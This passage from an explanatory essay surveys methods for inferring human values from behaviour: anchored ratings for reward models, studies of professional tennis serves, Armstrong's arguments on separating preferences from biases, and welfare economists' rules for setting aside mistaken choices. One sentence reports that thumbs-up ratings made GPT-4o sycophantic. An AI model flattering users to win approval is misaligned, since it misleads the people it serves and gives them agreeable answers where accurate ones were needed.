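s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 1. If 84% of raters call an answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the answer's mean and spread are both 1. If 60% call an answer acceptable and 40% call it excellent, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is about 2.

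The method assumes that values follow a bell curve, and it can fail when they don't. In the example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, mentioning the Pell Grant was worth −1 to 80% of customers and 10 to the rest. With any two thresholds between −1 and 10, 20% of customers say yes to both questions, so z₁ equals z₂, the formula divides by zero, and the two questions cannot recover the true average of 1.2. The method also assumes that raters grade by the same values that guide their comparisons. A rater who overlooks a missing clause when comparing lease summaries will probably overlook it when grading too, and call the summary excellent.

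Fang and colleagues took the anchor answers from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people. On MultiPref, a dataset with many split votes, a reward model trained with anchors from one of these judges agreed with a standard benchmark on 80.4% of pairs, compared with 73.2% for the same kind of model without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On a second benchmark, Bradley–Terry scored slightly higher than the model with anchors, 59.3% to 58.2%. The anchors recovered the true mean and spread in a simulation, but the gain on real data may come largely from information about good answers already encoded in the judges.

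### Serving to win

Reddy and colleagues gave their Lunar Lander players a goal to learn about the players' beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach with professionals, who already had a goal. They assumed that a server earns 1 for winning the service game (the run of points in which one player serves) and 0 for losing it, an assumption Rawat and Rust consider reasonable.

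Anderson and colleagues used crowdsourced records of tennis matches, which show whether each serve was aimed at the receiver's left, right or body, and what happened next. A server who wants only to win should always choose the direction with the best chance, so mixing directions is a mistake unless the server thinks they are about equally good. The real chances were not equal. Murray won 82% of the games he opened with a serve to Djokovic's left, and 50% of those he opened with a serve at Djokovic's body.

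The researchers then searched for the beliefs that best explained both the choices and the outcomes of the serves. These beliefs were about how likely a serve in a given direction was to land in, and how likely the server was to win the point if it did. They compared these beliefs with estimates from outcomes alone, and calculated how often each player would win by always serving in the best direction. The table gives the results for four of the ten pairs of players they examined most closely. The beliefs in the table were inferred on the assumption that the server plans the whole game.

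| Server and receiver | Service games won | Win rate implied by the inferred beliefs | Win rate with the calculated best serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 89% | 76% | 95% |

If the servers were planning the whole game, their serves make sense only if most of them were far too pessimistic about their own chances. Anderson and colleagues therefore also tested models in which servers plan only the current point or only the current serve. Of the ten pairs, planning the point fitted best for four, planning the serve for three and planning the game for one, while a purely descriptive model fitted best for the other two. Each kind of planner needs different beliefs to explain the same serves, so even when the reward is known, it is still hard to separate what people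 believe from how far ahead they think.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem was wrong beliefs rather than an inability to find the best serve. The direct evidence that servers could have won more often is strong, since better strategies existed for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface tested. But receivers would adapt to a server who always chose the same direction, so the real gains might be smaller, and only a field experiment could measure them. A reviewer also objected that players may know things missing from the records, such as how tired they are. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies improve the average chance of winning even without this information.

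#### Players who enjoy rallies

Even in professional sport, the goal may not be as clear as it looks. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database to study how much risk servers take. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often. A safer one leads to more rallies. In 2009 the economists Klaassen and Magnus had treated departures from the best balance as small inefficiencies. Dupuy instead assumes that players optimise perfectly and asks what they must want. In his model a server maximises

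(chance of winning the point) + (β − 1) × (chance of winning it in a rally)

where β, which is not the rationality parameter here, is the value of a point won in a rally when a point won by the serve alone counts as 1. Suppose a safe serve wins 50% of points, 30% of them in rallies when counted out of all points, and a risky serve wins 51%, with 25% in rallies. A player who cares only about winning takes the risk. One whose β is above 1.2 plays safe.

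Dupuy estimates that β is above 1 for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76 of them. Only three have a β significantly below 1. He calculates that if players cared only about winning, the share of points they win on their serve would rise by 0.4 percentage points. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000.

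If Dupuy is right, a coach who corrects cautious serves as mistakes takes away something players enjoy. His evidence is players' remarks about enjoyment and the observation that top players spend about 90% of their training on rallies, although servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. This is suggestive, but players might also practise rallies so much because they train badly, or because it improves their game more. A fear of double faults could also produce cautious serves. We can't tell from the serves alone which explanation is right, because Dupuy's method attributes to taste what others would call an error.

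What researchers learn from a task with a known goal, such as winning at tennis, may not carry over to tasks whose goal is unknown. Anderson and colleagues had to estimate beliefs separately for each pair of players, and Nadal's beliefs about Djokovic's backhand don't help predict how Nadal invests his money. A general habit, such as planning one point at a time, might carry over to other sports, but someone who plans that way in tennis may plan decades ahead for a pension. The known-reward algorithm of Shah and colleagues could rely on this kind of transfer because the simulated person planned the same way in every grid.

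### A few labelled mistakes

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) supplies the missing assumptions directly, as labelled examples: anchoring is a bias, people are at least weakly rational, and people often fail to think of courses of action they have never seen. An algorithm generalises from these labels to its own categories of preference, belief and bias, then applies these categories to everything else people do.

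In the optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough because they make other evidence usable. Psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels contain much about what people want and how they go wrong. Without labels, an algorithm can treat this text as more behaviour to predict, much as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech as something said for effect. Once it has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can start to read the psychology papers for their content.

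In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases do not form separate groups. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally similar to a taste, while hindsight bias and the illusion of control are quite different from anchoring and from each other. Evolution may also have reused the same parts of the brain for preferences and biases, as when moral judgements about purity draw on disgust. The algorithm would then learn categories that fit the labelled examples but fail elsewhere. More intelligence would not help, because the labels do not determine the boundary between preferences and biases.

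The language-model judge of Horter and colleagues gives the optimistic scenario some support, though only for biases that psychologists had already described.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests using people's approval as another source of evidence. People often disapprove of their own behaviour, such as putting off saving. If their preferences are the same when they act and when they judge, any difference between their actions and their judgments must come from bias. Comparing the two could reduce the number of labels required, but it can't show which one is biased. Approval can also mislead, as it did when thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic.

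### Simple rules for complicated values

If reasonable accounts of a person contain a great deal of information, a normative assumption that picks one out might have to be just as long. Armstrong argues that it need not be. Imagine an algorithm that searches a program's code for three things:

- a component that takes in the history so far and returns a number
- a component that takes in this number-giving component and the history, and returns an action
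- a guarantee that the program always chooses its actions in this way

If it finds all three, it reports the first component as the program's reward function. These instructions are short, but the resulting reward function may be enormous, just as the instruction "copy out the label" is short however long the label is.

No algorithm can perform this check on every possible program, but one can succeed on many. It would return nothing for a human brain, since people do not store their values in a separate component. Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate rule that works on people. Such a rule could contain many assumptions about human psychology, because it would not need to work on anything else. His argument shows that the rule may be much shorter than the values it finds, but gives no reason to think that a short rule for people exists.

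Armstrong's poker example helps explain why people manage without writing such rules down. Alice called Bob's bet either to win money or to lose to a man she likes. Armstrong agrees that we could find out which by watching how she responds to his flirting or what she tells her closest friends, but he points out that an Alice who wants Bob could behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We dismiss that possibility because it does not fit our idea of a human being. He describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people largely share this idea of a human being, and researchers could extract it and give it to an algorithm.

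A critic on the AI Alignment Forum objected that this is no easier than finding the values themselves. The rules by which I judge what you want are in my head, and my behaviour underdetermines them just as yours underdetermines your values. I may also misjudge you because I know too little or reason badly, so an algorithm that copied my judgement would need to account for how my judgement fails.

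Armstrong replied that the rules are more useful because they could be applied to anybody, whereas we can't learn one person's values from another's. He also thinks the rules are part of what we mean by human values, so there is no independent fact about values that they could get wrong. The critic accepted that this might save work but not that it made the problem conceptually easier. Armstrong conceded that extracting the rules is as hard as extracting the preferences, though he thinks neither task is hopeless. The proposal therefore moves the identification problem from values to judgements about values, but researchers would have to solve it only once rather than for every person.

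#### Looking inside the head

He is hopeful because the theorems leave out what happens inside a person's head. He proposes to define someone's basic preferences using the models in their brain. When a person imagines a situation and judges it better or worse than another, that judgement counts as a preference, unless their other preferences overrule it.

If we could read their thoughts, we could distinguish the two Alices, but we would still have to decide what counts as their values. When you imagine what your sister wants, your brain contains a model of her that makes its own judgements of better and worse, and a scanner would have to avoid attributing those judgements to you. We would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they do not, although people's attitudes to their own reflexes do. His critic expected most neuroscientists to say that they can't identify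 such models now and won't be able to in ten years, but still called this approach the most promising way to learn values.

The pessimistic scenario can also arise if we look in the brain for the ability people use to interpret one another and take our definition of a mistake from it. If that ability is mixed up with everything else the brain does, we would need to know what we were looking for before we could find it.

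### Which choices to set aside

Welfare economists have a more modest approach, which discards some choices instead of modelling the mind. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) describe each choice by the available options and by its *ancillary conditions*, circumstances such as the time of day or the order of the dishes that should not affect what is good for the person. When choices conflict, their rule gives no ranking by itself, but economists may set aside the choices they have reason to distrust and apply the rule to the rest.

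Bernheim and Rangel want the reasons for treating a choice as a mistake to come from evidence about how the person handled information, such as tests of attention or memory, and not from a view that the choice was unwise. American visitors to London sometimes look left and step into traffic coming from the right. We don't conclude that they wanted to be hit, because we know they didn't notice the cars.

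Suppose the canteen customer always picks salad when ordering the day before, but picks cake on 80 days out of 100 at the counter. Without exclusions, Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't rank the dishes. If we set aside the choices at the counter because the sight of cake distorts them, the rule ranks salad higher. If we instead set aside the advance orders because people underestimate how much they will enjoy cake, the remaining choices still conflict, since the customer sometimes takes salad at the counter. The economist first decides which circumstances should not matter, then which choices are suspect. Psychological evidence can show that the sight of cake changes the choice, but not, on its own, that the change is a distortion.

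The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices can reveal some mistakes if we add a modest assumption about preferences. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails five times in a row, and a gambler who can bet on tails to win $12 or on heads to win $10 chooses heads. If the gambler cares only about the money, they must think heads is more likely, which is a factual mistake. This assumption would fail for someone who enjoys betting on heads, just as assuming a reward of 1 for winning would fail for Dupuy's tennis players.

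No such fact settles how the canteen customer should weigh pleasure today against health in ten years, the difficulty Infante and colleagues raised about Joe. If the customer predicts the health effects wrongly, we could correct that. If they know the effects and still choose cake, calling the choice a mistake is a judgement about how much the future should count. Economists who make such judgements for a government usually have to defend them in public. For an AI assistant, the developer decides what is suspect, and in Horter and colleagues' method a language model decided it separately for each comparison.
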